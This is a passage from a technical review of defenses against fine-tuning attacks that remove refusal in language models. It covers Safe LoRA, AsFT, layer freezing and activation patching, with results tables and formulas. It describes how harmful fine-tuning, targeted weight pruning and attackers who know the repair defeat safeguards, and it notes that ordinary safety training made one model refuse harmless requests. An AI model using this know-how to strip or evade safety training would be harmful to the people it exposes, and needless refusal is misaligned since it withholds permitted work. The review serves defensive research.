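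The adaptive method also worked on mixed data. When 1 to 9 percent of the training examples were harmful, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to at most 4.7 percent of the test prompts, compared with 86 percent or more without a defense, and it followed ordinary instructions nearly as well as the undefended model. This is partly because the loss gives little weight to a harmful reply when the risk estimate is high, so the model hardly trains on it. The method in effect filters out most of the harmful training, which can work wherever safety behavior resides in the model. An older constraint of fixed strength came close to the adaptive method on Llama-3.1-8B, with 4.3 percent harmful replies in the all-harmful test, but on Qwen2.5-7B it allowed 13.7 percent, compared with 5.7 percent for the adaptive method.

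### Forgetting as a rival explanation

Much of this evidence fits the idea that models forget refusal as they would any other recently learned skill. Damage increases with the number of training steps, replaying old data helps, and limiting how far the weights move helps more. More safety data also helps. Increasing it from 500 to 5,000 examples lowered Booster's harmful score in the standard test from 26.6 to 8.3, and Vaccine's from 60.2 to 28.3.

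Interference describes these results better than the simplest version of forgetting, in which any new training wears away the old skill. In Booster's experiments, training on SST2 alone left the harmful score almost unchanged, and only the harmful examples did serious damage. (General instruction data, which Qi and colleagues used, does more damage than SST2.) The harmful examples interfere because they teach new answers to the kind of question that safety training covered. But both accounts would also predict this interference.

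A model can remember its safety examples better without behaving more safely. When Huang and colleagues varied the strength of Vaccine's perturbation, the model's final loss on the safety examples fell from 0.0437 at the weakest setting to 0.0075 at a stronger one, so it had forgotten much less of them, but the harmful score stayed at 54.4. The score fell only with even stronger perturbations, reaching 44.2 at the strongest, and by then the loss had stopped falling. The model had seen those examples 50 times during safety training and could have memorized them without generalizing to new questions. Loss on old examples, the usual measure of forgetting in these papers, is therefore a poor predictor of whether a model will still refuse new harmful requests.

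The partial success of these defenses doesn't favor a localized refusal mechanism over a distributed assistant character, because limiting how much training changes the whole network would help preserve either one. Distinguishing the two would require either comparing different parts of the network, which only T-Vaccine attempts, or measuring something besides harmful replies and task accuracy, such as honesty or tone. Research on broader changes of character has combined replay of ordinary data with measurements of this second kind.

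The models in the 2024 experiments would also have been poor subjects for such measurements. In Booster's tests with clean data, the model with ordinary safety training reached only 81.5 percent accuracy on the film reviews, while the Booster model reached 92.9 percent. Booster's developers suspect that ordinary safety training taught the model to refuse even harmless requests. A base model that refuses so indiscriminately has learned a habit, but probably not yet the stable set of traits the character account describes.

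## Does safety occupy a direction in the weights that Safe LoRA can preserve?

*Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) is based on the assumption that safety training moved the weights in identifiable directions, and that a later weight update does little harm if it stays within those directions. This assumption is much more specific than those behind Vaccine, Booster or Lisa. The provider applies Safe LoRA as a repair after the customer's training, using only the weights of the aligned model and of an unaligned one, with no safety data or further training.

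### How the repair works

For each weight matrix, the provider first subtracts the unaligned weights from the aligned ones:

V = W_aligned − W_unaligned

The unaligned model is normally the base model, so V contains everything that assistant training changed, including the ability to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Hsu and colleagues also made an unaligned model by training on harmful data, and the repair worked about equally well with it. Either both versions of V contain the same safety directions, or the exact directions matter less than the theory implies.

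From V, the provider builds a matrix C that is meant to keep only the part of an update that lies in the safety subspace. The next step measures how far C turns the update ΔW away from its original direction:

s = ⟨ΔW, CΔW⟩ / (‖ΔW‖ ‖CΔW‖)

The angle brackets mean multiplying the two matrices entry by entry and adding up the products, so s is a cosine, equal to 1 when C leaves the direction of ΔW unchanged. If s is below a threshold τ, Safe LoRA replaces ΔW with CΔW. Otherwise it keeps ΔW, which preserves part of what the customer's model has learned.

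Suppose an update has two components, (0.6, 0.8), so its length is 1, and the safety direction is (1, 0). Projection leaves (0.6, 0), and s is 0.6, so Safe LoRA would apply the projection at a threshold of 0.7 but not at 0.35. The matched control shrinks the original update to length 0.6, giving (0.36, 0.48). If all the harm came from the second component, projection would remove it completely, while the control would leave more than half. But if the customer's task also depended on the second component, projection would destroy performance on that task too.

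Uniform shrinkage is an imperfect control because it keeps more of the original update than projection does, even when both leave an update of the same length. Measured along the original update, the projected version retains 0.36 and the shrunken version 0.6. In general, a projection that leaves a fraction c of the update's length retains c² along the original direction, while uniform shrinkage retains c. Projection can therefore beat shrinkage just by leaving less of what the model learned, whichever directions it keeps. A projection onto random directions that left an update of the same size would be a better control.

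### What the formula does to an update

In its exact form, the projection is

Ĉ = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

This is the standard formula for projecting onto the columns of V. It works as intended when V has few columns, or when its columns span only part of the space. But if V is square and has full rank, (VᵀV)⁻¹ equals V⁻¹(Vᵀ)⁻¹, and

Ĉ = V V⁻¹ (Vᵀ)⁻¹ Vᵀ = I

The matrices that Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned in Llama-2-7B-Chat are square, and the difference between two trained models will usually have full rank, even if a few directions account for most of it. With full rank, the exact projection would be the identity matrix I and would remove nothing.

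Their main experiments used a faster formula, which they describe as an approximation:

C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖

where ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries. It behaves quite differently. A singular value decomposition splits V into perpendicular directions uᵢ with strengths σᵢ, and C multiplies the part of the update along each uᵢ by σᵢ²/‖V‖. The operator therefore rescales every component of the update instead of keeping some and removing others. If V has strengths 2 and 1 along the two axes of the example, the update (0.6, 0.8) becomes about (1.07, 0.36). If V is ten times smaller, it becomes (0.107, 0.036). The exact projection would leave (0.6, 0.8) in both cases.

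C's multipliers add up to ‖V‖, so they average ‖V‖/4,096 across the 4,096 directions of a Llama-2-7B matrix. Unless ‖V‖ is extremely large, C shrinks most of the update to nearly zero, and much of Safe LoRA's effect could come simply from this shrinkage.

Hsu and colleagues also tested the exact formula, with a puzzling result. It lowered the average harmfulness rating of a model trained on purely harmful data to 1.18 on a scale from 1 to 5, while an identity matrix would have left the rating at 4.66. Their V may not have had full rank, or rounding errors in inverting a nearly singular matrix may have changed the result.

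### What Safe LoRA achieved

Hsu and colleagues used the test questions and GPT-4 rating method from the original 2023 attack study. Llama-2-7B-Chat averaged 1.058 before fine-tuning. The table shows the results after three kinds of fine-tuning. The quality measure is MT-Bench, a conversation test scored from 1 to 10, except for the summaries, where it is the percentage overlap with reference summaries.

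| Training data | Harmfulness, unrepaired | Harmfulness, Safe LoRA | Quality, unrepaired | Quality, Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 4.66 | 1.055 | 4.54 | 6.34 |
| 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples | 2.63 | 1.297 | 50.66 | 49.79 |
| Alpaca, about 50,000 everyday instructions | 2.25 | 1.09 | 5.06 | 5.62 |

The first row provides little evidence about a safety direction, because deleting the whole LoRA update would have produced nearly the same model. Hsu and colleagues applied the repair to every matrix that LoRA had changed, and the result was almost indistinguishable from the original model, which had scored 6.31 on MT-Bench.

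The summarization task is a better test because fine-tuning had taught the model a useful skill that the repair could damage. With a threshold of 0.35, Safe LoRA changed only 7 of the 64 matrices that LoRA had trained. The share of harmful prompts that the model did not refuse fell from 45.45 to 8.79 percent, and its summaries remained far better than those of the original model, which had scored 34. The large effect of changing so few matrices is some support for a localized mechanism. But Hsu and colleagues did not report deleting the update in those seven matrices, or altering seven others, so it is unclear whether the alignment directions contributed to the effect.

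On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Safe LoRA had to change about 35 percent of the matrices to get a good result. After training on the mixed data, the model failed to refuse 10.30 percent of prompts with Safe LoRA, down from 20.61 percent without it. This was slightly worse than the 8.48 percent that Hsu and colleagues got by adding ten safety examples to the training data.

### Testing the subspace against random ones

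Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, supplied the missing controls. They worked with five models from the Llama and Qwen families, with about 1 to 7 billion parameters. For each weight matrix, they took the difference between the aligned and base models and found its strongest directions by singular value decomposition. With U for the matrix whose columns are the k strongest directions, they projected updates with

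P = UUᵀ

This is a true projection, and it avoids the identity problem as long as k is smaller than the total number of directions. One control used k randomly chosen directions from the alignment difference, and the other used directions from a random matrix.

They then fine-tuned each aligned model separately on 20,000 mathematics problems and on 4,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs. The share of an update's squared size that survived projection grew steadily with k and was about the same for harmful and useful updates and across all three kinds of subspace. If the top alignment directions carried safety, that share should have differed between harmful and useful updates.

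The projected models did behave differently. The table shows the results when Ponkshe and colleagues kept a quarter of the directions. Accuracy is measured on school mathematics problems for the models trained on mathematics. Harmfulness is an average rating from 1 to 5 for the models trained on harmful data.

| Model | Accuracy before and after training | Top quarter | Random quarters | Harmfulness before and after training | Top quarter | Random quarters |
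|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.13, 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.16–0.17 | 2.80, 4.07 | 3.29 | 3.05–3.11 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.20, 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 1.74, 3.41 | 2.34 | 1.91 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 0.47, 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 1.55, 2.09 | 1.80 | 1.65–1.66 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 0.61, 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 1.47, 2.16 | 1.71 | 1.50–1.55 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 0.74, 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 1.30, 2.12 | 1.56 | 1.40–1.44 |

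Keeping the part of a harmful update that lay in the top alignment directions made every model more harmful than keeping a random part of about the same size. Safe LoRA assumes the opposite. The same directions usually amplified mathematical learning too, so Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any update in these directions has a large effect on behavior. The evidence is weaker for mathematics than for harm, since the gap is only one point on two of the models and slightly reversed on the largest Qwen.

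Their second experiment used training data closer to what a real customer might upload, a mixture of 80 percent mathematics and 20 percent harmful data. After training, they removed the top alignment directions from the update instead of keeping them. Harmfulness and mathematical accuracy fell together. Removing the top directions reduced accuracy more than removing random ones did, and it reduced harmfulness at a similar rate, so targeting the alignment directions brought no benefit.

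Perhaps a safety subspace exists elsewhere in the weights. To check, Ponkshe and colleagues measured the overlap between the dominant directions of different updates:

overlap = ‖QᵀR‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

Here the columns of Q and of R are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the two subspaces, and k₁ and k₂ are the subspaces' dimensions. The overlap is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 when one contains the other. Alignment and harmful training affect safety in opposite ways, so a dedicated safety subspace should appear in both updates. All pairs overlapped more than chance predicts, but the overlap between alignment and harmful updates was not the largest in any layer of any model. Useful and harmful updates overlapped more than alignment and harmful updates did.

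The results held for projections of single layers and for a model whose safety training used direct preference optimization instead. The projected models kept their general knowledge and did not start refusing innocent questions, so neither lost knowledge nor excessive refusal explains the harmfulness scores.

The study has weaknesses, however. Harmful training raised the Qwen models' harmfulness ratings by less than a point, leaving little room to detect a selective effect. Ponkshe and colleagues derived a second subspace from models they had trained for safety alone, but those models were hardly safe. The Llama-2 version had a harmfulness rating of 3.54, compared with 1.74 for Meta's chat model. The analysis also covers only linear subspaces.

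This result is compatible with the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues. Ponkshe and colleagues also compared activations on harmful and mathematical prompts and found broadly overlapping subspaces, but this kind of comparison mainly reflects the directions in which activations vary most. One direction can control refusal while accounting for little of that variation. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that such directions exist in a given model and dispute only that they form a stable, safety-specific subspace that a defender could preserve through further training.

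### Removing the strongest directions of the update

A repair can also use only the fine-tuning update, without information about alignment. Lee and colleagues deleted the update's two strongest singular directions. After short fine-tuning runs that changed only the attention matrices, this restored the refusal rate to between 0.76 and 1.00 on four models, across three random seeds and up to five harmful dataset sizes. On three of the four models, the rate returned to 1.00 in every run.

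Harmful fine-tuning may remove refusal through a couple of directions per matrix, but further tests on Llama-3.1-8B indicate that this depends on the training setup. The repair recovered 99 percent of the original refusal rate when Lee and colleagues trained four types of weight matrix, but 74 percent when they trained all seven. When they also trained for eight passes over the data instead of three, it recovered 35 percent. A customer might make these ordinary choices for innocent reasons, and an attacker who knew about the repair could defeat it entirely.

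Longer training seems to make the repair less effective mostly by making the update larger. Between one pass and eight, the update grew to more than three times its earlier size. It also became more concentrated, with the top two directions' share of its squared size rising from 50 to 61 percent, yet removing them helped less. The part that remained after the repair was about three times as large as after one pass, and apparently large enough to suppress refusal on its own.

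The repair also removed some of the improvement the customer wanted from fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues tested it on nine models fine-tuned on a mix of harmful and ordinary examples, deleting only as many directions as needed to restore refusal. On average, the repaired models kept 98 percent of the improvement in predicting reference answers. They kept only 28 percent of the improvement in word overlap between their own answers and the references, a loss that a provider would miss by checking only the first measure.

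Lee and colleagues then compared a Safe LoRA-style projection with uniform shrinkage on Llama-3.1-8B. They divided VVᵀ by the square of V's largest singular value, so no component could grow, and applied the result to every trained matrix. The table shows the share of harmful prompts refused. The informed attackers had prepared for the deletion of the two strongest directions, not for projection.

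| Treatment of the update | Share of size left | Ordinary attack, all matrix types | Ordinary attack, attention only | Informed attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00–0.06 |
| Alignment projection | 0.08–0.17 | 0.88–0.96 | 0.80–0.94 | 0.92–0.98 |
| Uniform shrinkage to the same size | 0.08–0.17 | 0.48–0.78 | 0.28–0.70 | 0.92–0.98 |
| Random subspace of the same dimension | 0.42–0.46 | 0.02–0.36 | 0.02–0.22 | 0.44–0.96 |

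Projection clearly beat shrinkage against ordinary attacks, which is the best controlled evidence in favor of Safe LoRA's directions. The two did equally well against the informed attackers, so the choice of directions didn't help in that case. Both removed more than four-fifths of the update's size. These runs used purely harmful data, so they don't show how much performance on a customer's task would have survived.

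The alignment projection's advantage against ordinary attacks may also arise because a projected update keeps less of its original direction than a shrunken update of equal length, as in the two-dimensional example. A random projection would have been the right comparison, but the one tested left roughly three to five times as much of the update as the alignment projection did, so it was bound to repair less. Nobody has yet compared the alignment projection with a random one that leaves an update of the same size.

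The threshold also matters a great deal. When Lee and colleagues set it at 0.5, which left many matrices unprojected, refusal after the ordinary attacks was again at most 0.04.

### The case for a safety direction

The idea still has support from three studies published in 2026, each of which used it to build a better defense. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, describe the region of safe weights as a narrow basin. Starting from an aligned model, they moved the weights a long way along the alignment direction (aligned minus unaligned weights) with little loss of safety. Moving them in the direction of a harmful update made the model unsafe quickly. Their defense therefore adds a penalty to the customer's training loss:

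loss = task loss + λ ‖(I − Ĉ)ΔW‖²

AsFT penalizes changes perpendicular to the alignment direction. In tests, Llama-2-7B-Chat was fine-tuned to sort news articles by topic, using data that was up to 20 percent harmful. AsFT had an average harmful score of 4.08, compared with 6.76 for Safe LoRA and 21.52 for ordinary fine-tuning. Its accuracy of 83.78 percent was as good as ordinary fine-tuning's and nearly three points higher than Safe LoRA's.

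The defense works well, but the geometric explanation for it is less convincing. Yang and colleagues argue that harmful updates are perpendicular to the alignment direction because the cosine between them averaged 0.0006, compared with 0.0085 for random directions. Both numbers are close to zero, as expected for almost any two unrelated directions among millions of weights. Being perpendicular to the alignment direction can't be what makes an update dangerous, because random directions are nearly perpendicular to it too, and moderate random changes left safety intact in earlier work that Yang and colleagues build on.

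AsFT's penalty has the same algebraic problem as Safe LoRA. If Ĉ comes from a square matrix of full rank, I − Ĉ is zero and the penalty disappears. If Ĉ comes from a single direction through all the weights, the penalty covers nearly the whole update and works much like a limit on how far the weights can move. AsFT did better than Lisa, which uses such a limit, but the main results don't include a version of AsFT with a plain penalty on ‖ΔW‖², which is the comparison needed to isolate the effect of the alignment direction.

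Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, soften Safe LoRA's repair. They find the directions that account for 95 percent of V's squared size, on both the input and the output side of each weight matrix. They then split the update into four blocks, depending on whether its inputs and outputs fall inside or outside those directions. The block that is inside on both sides stays as it is, and the method multiplies each of the others by

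γ = 1 / (1 + E / E_ref)

where E is the block's squared size and E_ref is the squared size of the untouched block plus 5 percent of the total. Small blocks survive almost unchanged, while one that makes up nearly the whole update shrinks to about a twentieth.

Marchenko Breneur and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 19,000 examples of following detailed instructions and 1,000 unsafe examples. Gemma-3-4B failed to refuse 48.85 percent of harmful prompts after ordinary LoRA, 4.04 percent after Safe LoRA and 1.35 percent after CSULoRA. Both defenses also left the model slightly better at following instructions than ordinary LoRA did. Safe LoRA did not help Llama-3.2-3B, which failed to refuse 62.12 percent of harmful prompts, compared with 60.58 percent after ordinary LoRA. CSULoRA reduced the figure to 1.73 percent and kept about 60 percent of the improvement in following instructions. Safe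 LoRA's threshold here was 0.5. Lee and colleagues found that a similar projection restored almost no refusal at that value.

In the Gemma result, a repair removed the harm and kept the benefit, which contradicts the claim that harm and usefulness must fall together, at least for this task and mixture. This doesn't show that V identified the harmful part, because harmful examples made up only 5 percent of the data and their effect may have been easier to shrink away than that of the 19,000 others. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues compared CSULoRA with five other defenses, but not with uniform shrinkage, and they trained with a single random seed.

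In *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined gradients instead of the difference between two finished models. The gradient of a loss shows how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. They found that gradients from safety examples occupy relatively few directions, while gradients from task examples spread over many more, and the two often conflict. They could also estimate the main safety direction from a single example.

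The conflict has a simple consequence. A training step of size η on the task moves the weights by −ηg, where g is the task gradient. If q is the gradient of the loss on safety examples, that loss changes by approximately

−η (q · g)

When the task and safety gradients point in opposing directions, their dot product, q · g, is negative and the safety loss rises. Safety-preserving fine-tuning removes the conflicting part of the task gradient, and it reportedly recovers nearly all of the original safety without hurting the task. Repeated conflict would also help explain why other defenses weaken as training continues. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B trained with the defense Lisa gave harmful replies 12.0 percent of the time after five passes through 100 harmful examples, and 55.8 percent after twenty.

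These findings are compatible with Ponkshe and colleagues' results because a gradient describes the effect of small changes at the current weights, while V is the total change that assistant training made to the weights. Safety gradients may also occupy few directions because refusals tend to resemble one another, and similar examples produce similar gradients wherever the behavior resides. Comparing safety gradients with those from another task that has equally uniform answers would show how much of the pattern is specific to safety.

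### Losing safety and storing it

These studies use "safety direction" to mean different things. V is the change that assistant training made to the weights. The strongest directions of a harmful update show how one training run removed refusal. A safety gradient shows which small changes would weaken safe behavior fastest. If safety were stored along a single direction that training could only write or erase, harmful fine-tuning should reverse the change from assistant training, and the three should roughly coincide. The near-zero cosines in AsFT and the overlaps that Ponkshe and colleagues measured both indicate that harmful fine-tuning usually doesn't reverse that change.

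A model with two weights shows how this can happen. Suppose the strength of refusal is r = ab, and the base model has a = 0 and b = 1, so it never refuses. Assistant training raises a to 1, which gives r = 1 and V = (1, 0). Harmful fine-tuning then lowers b to 0, an update of (0, −1). This removes refusal without changing a, the weight that assistant training changed. The gradient of r at the aligned model is (1, 1), so refusal weakens fastest along (−1, −1), which differs from the directions of both V and the harmful update. Both weights are necessary for refusal, so it is not stored in either one.

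Projecting the harmful update onto V gives (0, 0) and restores refusal completely, even though the update had no component in the safety direction. Shrinking the update to zero would have worked just as well. A different update, (−1, 0), would undo the assistant training. It lies entirely along V, so its similarity to its own projection is 1. No threshold below 1 would flag it, and the projection would leave it unchanged. A subspace that contains a vector also contains its opposite, so an exact projection that preserves movement toward safety also preserves the reverse movement.

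## Does protecting the layers where refusal is found protect refusal?

In the two-weight example, even if a defender freezes a, the weight that assistant training changed, harmful training can still remove refusal by lowering b. To test whether this happens in real models, researchers have looked for the weights or layers that refusal depends on, frozen them, and repeated the fine-tuning.

### Sparse weights

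Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, searched two Llama-2 chat models for individual weights that matter for safety and for little else. They scored each weight w by

I(w) = average of |w · ∂L/∂w|

where L is the model's loss on an example reply. The score estimates how much the loss would change if w were set to zero. They computed it once on refusals of harmful requests and once on answers to ordinary instructions, and then selected the weights that ranked high on the first list but not on the second.

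Wei and colleagues had to compare the two lists to remove the 7B model's safety behavior while keeping most of its accuracy. When they deleted the weights with the highest safety scores, regardless of what else those weights did, the model lost its safety behavior, but its average accuracy on six standard tests also fell from 58 to about 35 percent. When they compared the lists to choose which weights to delete, removing fewer than 3 percent of the weights left the model refusing almost no harmful requests and kept its accuracy above 50 percent. With a similar method for low-rank components, deleting only about 2.5 percent of them was enough.

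These deletions support the first claim of the localized account, that changing a small part of the model changes refusal and little else. The evidence for the second claim, that keeping that part intact keeps refusal intact, is much weaker. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on ordinary Alpaca instructions while freezing the weights with the highest safety scores. After ten examples, the model failed to refuse 53 percent of harmful requests with nothing frozen and 23 percent with two-thirds of the weights frozen. After a hundred examples, the figures were 94 and 89 percent. Freezing any two-thirds of a network's weights slows learning, so even the benefit at ten examples is weak evidence about where refusal is located. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the old mechanism, which is easy if the mechanism is sparse.

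### Safety layers

Scattered weights may be the wrong thing to freeze. Li, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, looked for a continuous band of layers instead. They put every prompt into the same template, so the last token before the reply was always the same and entered the network as the same vector. At each layer, they measured how far apart that token's vectors were for pairs of ordinary prompts and for pairs of one ordinary and one malicious prompt. In the first few layers, the distances were similar for both kinds of pair. From a certain middle layer on, the mixed pairs separated faster, and after several more layers the difference between the two kinds of pair leveled off.

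Li and colleagues found the edges of the band by multiplying the weights of a group of layers by a number close to 1 and counting how many of 721 harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts the model refused. Llama-2-7b-chat normally refused 169 of them. Multiplying the weights of layers 6 to 14 by 1.15 raised this to 297, while starting the group at layer 5 gave only 189. The band was layers 6 to 12 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and layers 11 to 15 in Phi-3-mini, both of which have 32 layers.

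The answer depends on the method, though. Zhao, Li and colleagues, a separate team working at the same time, looked for safety layers by pruning layers and measuring how much safety was lost. According to Li and colleagues, the two teams' results for Llama-2 differ entirely. Perhaps the layers that increase refusals when strengthened are not the ones whose removal most reduces safety.

Li and colleagues' defense freezes the band during the customer's training, and its results at first seemed to support localization. They trained four models on harmless examples whose replies opened with words of agreement. The share of malicious questions the models were willing to answer rose by an average of 58.0 percentage points without the freeze and 2.8 points with it. Freezing the same proportion of weights, but selecting them with Wei and colleagues' method, hardly helped, and freezing other groups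 of consecutive layers did not preserve safety either.

Freezing the layers worked less well when the fine-tuning data contained harmful examples. With 50 harmful examples added to 1,000 ordinary ones, Llama-2-7b-chat answered 7.9 percent of malicious questions, compared with 26.0 percent without the freeze. With 200, it answered 68.3 percent, compared with 93.5 percent. Lee and colleagues overlook these mixtures when they describe the defense as tested only on backdoors and ordinary instructions. Nobody had yet tested it on purely harmful data from an attacker who knew which layers were frozen.

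### Restoring refusal with the original model's states

Lee and colleagues ran that test in 2026, but they first located refusal by a different method, activation patching. They gave the same prompt to an aligned model and to a copy damaged by harmful fine-tuning. At one chosen layer, they replaced the damaged model's whole hidden state with the aligned model's, while it processed the prompt and at every token it generated. The layers above kept their damaged weights. If the patched model refuses, those layers can still turn an undamaged state into a refusal, which suggests that the damage that prevents refusal lies at or below the chosen layer.

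Refusal returned abruptly as patching moved to deeper layers. In Llama-3.1-8B trained on 100 harmful examples, patching at layer 12 restored refusal on at most 5 percent of harmful prompts, while patching at layer 15 restored it on 77 to 91 percent. Lee and colleagues define the transition depth as the shallowest tested layer at which patching restores at least half as much refusal as patching at the last layer does. It was about halfway through the layers in four of their six models, two-thirds of the way through in Qwen2.5-14B and four-fifths of the way through in Yi-1.5-9B.

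Lee and colleagues also patched in the aligned model's states from other prompts, to test whether inserting any outside state would turn a harmful reply into a generic refusal. States from a benign prompt restored refusal on at most 10 percent of harmful prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, states from a different harmful prompt worked about half as well as states from the same prompt in the middle layers, and just as well at layer 27. It seems that the middle layers hold information about the particular request, while the late layers hold something closer to a general decision to refuse.

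### Freezing every layer up to the transition

If the decisive damage lies at or below the transition depth, a provider should be able to prevent it by freezing every layer up to that point. Lee and colleagues froze those layers and trained the rest on 100 harmful examples, with three random seeds per model. As a control, they froze the same number of layers at the other end of the model. The table gives percentages of harmful test prompts. "Unsafe" is the share of replies that a safety classifier judged unsafe.

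| Model | Layers frozen | Refused before attack | Refused, no freeze | Refused, freeze | Unsafe, no freeze | Unsafe, freeze | Unsafe, matched freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Lowest 18 of 32 | 92–96 | 0 | 0–1 | 94–98 | 89–92 | 96–97 |
| Tulu-3-8B | Lowest 16 of 32 | 99–100 | 1–6 | 0–3 | 89–94 | 53–74 | 89–92 |
| OLMo-2-7B | Lowest 17 of 32 | 99–100 | 0–2 | 0–2 | 84–94 | 49–72 | 84–88 |
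| OLMo-2-13B | Lowest 21 of 40 | 99–100 | 0–2 | 0–1 | 89–95 | 23–63 | 89–96 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Lowest 32 of 48 | 97–99 | 0–1 | 0 | 92–98 | 65–84 | 77–89 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | Lowest 40 of 48 | 91–93 | 0 | 0–1 | 87–96 | 70–86 | 92–97 |

Freezing these layers preserved essentially no refusals on any model. These runs used LoRA, and full fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B gave the same result. Lee and colleagues also froze the bands that Li and colleagues had published, using full fine-tuning on the same four models. Refusal rates were at most 19 percent, and they could not distinguish the published band from an equally wide band elsewhere on any model. Li and colleagues had found an advantage over matched controls on milder data, but it disappeared under direct harmful training.

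Patching the frozen models showed where the new damage was. In Llama-3.1-8B, the transition moved from layer 15 to layers 27 and 28. It had to move up somewhat, because the frozen layers are identical in both models and patching there changes nothing. But that explains a move only to layer 18, the lowest trainable layer, and patching at layers 18, 21 and 24 still restored almost no refusals. The shift was smaller in the other five models, with the new transition two to nine layers above the frozen ones. Patching in the opposite direction gave consistent results on Llama. When Lee and colleagues inserted the attacked model's states into the aligned model at layers 28 to 31, refusal fell from at least 93 percent to zero. Inserting states from a model fine-tuned on harmless data left refusal at 70 percent or more.

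The original attack had changed Llama's upper layers too, but those changes could not remove refusal when the state reaching them was undamaged. Once training could change only the upper layers, it changed each of them more, and that was enough to remove refusal. The patching experiment correctly identified what one training run had damaged, but the defense also depended on what another run would damage if the layers damaged the first time were protected, and patching can't show that.

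Refusal can be bypassed this way because its signal has to persist through to the output. In the undamaged models, removing the refusal direction at the final layer alone eliminated refusal. The lowest layers are just as vulnerable, and freezing any band of middle layers leaves them trainable. When Lee and colleagues let training change only the lowest four layers, refusal fell to between 0 and 32 percent on all six models, and at least half the replies were unsafe.

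The middle layers may still matter for refusal in the undamaged model. But freezing them did not protect refusal, which undermines the second claim of the localized account, at least for the regions tested so far.

### Where freezing still helps

The same freeze worked well on some models when there were very few harmful examples. After five examples, the frozen Llama-3.1-8B refused 91 to 96 percent of harmful prompts, compared with 16 to 24 percent for the matched control and at most 5 percent with no freeze. Its refusal rate stayed high after ten examples but had collapsed by 25. OLMo-2-7B still refused 95 to 98 percent after 25 examples, compared with 30 to 50 percent for its control. Tulu and Qwen kept some of their refusals after 25 examples. On Yi, the control did almost as well as the freeze after ten examples, so the result there doesn't clearly depend on the position of the frozen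 layers.

A provider is more likely to meet data that is mostly ordinary. When Lee and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 100 examples, five of them harmful, the frozen model refused 74 to 92 percent of harmful prompts, while the matched control refused 2 to 6 percent. The frozen model also learned most of what the unfrozen one did about the ordinary task. With 15 harmful examples instead of five, the frozen model refused only 8 to 14 percent of harmful prompts. Freezing is therefore useful against accidental contamination, but a customer can defeat it by adding more harmful data.

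Because these runs always used 100 examples in total, we can't separate the effect of the number of harmful examples from the effect of their share. Comparing the two studies suggests that the share matters as well. With Llama-2's published band frozen, the model answered 25.6 percent of malicious questions in Li and colleagues' test after training on 100 harmful examples mixed with 1,000 ordinary ones. In Lee and colleagues' test, training on 100 harmful examples alone made over 80 percent of its replies unsafe. The comparison is rough because the training settings and measures differed.

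The models differed most clearly when almost the entire network was frozen. When only the last layer could change, 100 harmful examples still reduced refusal to 13 percent or less on Llama, Tulu, Qwen and Yi. OLMo-2-7B kept refusing 66 to 73 percent of harmful prompts, and OLMo-2-13B refused 90 to 96 percent and gave no unsafe replies. When the one trainable layer was instead at the bottom of OLMo-2-13B, results were worse and much more variable, with refusal ranging from 58 to 96 percent. The position of the trainable layer therefore matters in the OLMo models, not only the amount of training allowed. It is unknown why training their last layers weakens refusal so little. A defense that permits changes to only one layer would be of little use to most customers.

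The pattern fits a localized mechanism that fine-tuning tends to disable by one route but can disable by others. It is less consistent with a small change that has no particular location, because in several of these tests freezing the same number of layers elsewhere gave much less protection.

### Safe replies without a refusal

The table's unsafe columns show that, in every model, freezing the layers up to the transition left fewer unsafe replies than no freeze did, even though refusal stayed near zero. On most models, the matched freeze reduced unsafe replies little or not at all. Across the six models, the share of replies that had no refusal phrase but were judged safe by the classifier rose from 7 to 30 percent.

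Only one of the 535 such replies from the frozen models was degenerate by Lee and colleagues' tests for repetition and incoherence, and the median length was 55 words. Two-thirds contained an explicit legal or ethical warning. Typically, the reply restated the request, as if the model were about to comply, and then described the act as illegal or unkind. For example, when asked to teach people to harass others online, the frozen Llama answered that it is best to be respectful.

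If safety behavior is localized, this could mean that explicit refusal and the judgment behind it depend on different parts of the network. Training the upper layers would remove the tendency to refuse, while the frozen lower layers would still supply the information that a request is harmful. Localization studies would then have found a mechanism for the wording of refusals more than for safety as a whole.

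The character account explains the same replies more directly. An assistant that has lost its usual way of declining but still disapproves of harassment would reply like this. If its disposition survives in the lower layers, some of its behavior should remain safe even when it no longer refuses. But a warning is only one sign of a character, and Lee and colleagues did not measure honesty, tone or concern for the user. A base model's training data also contains many sentences that pair a crime with the word "illegal," so the model may produce the remark without any assistant character.

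Poor learning doesn't explain the difference on Llama-3.1-8B, though the frozen models might have picked up the opening of the harmful training replies before the content. In the full fine-tuning runs on Llama, the model with its lower layers frozen fitted the training data about as well as the unfrozen model did, and the matched control fitted it much worse. Yet the control's replies were more harmful than the frozen model's. However, Llama also showed the smallest effect in the LoRA runs, with 27 such replies out of 300, compared with 161 for OLMo-2-13B.

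Qwen is the most extreme case. When only its last layer could change, it refused just 7 to 10 percent of harmful prompts, but at most 3 percent of its replies were unsafe. The low refusal rate suggests that the attack succeeded, although it almost completely failed when measured by harmful score.

### Why harmful prompts stay recognizable

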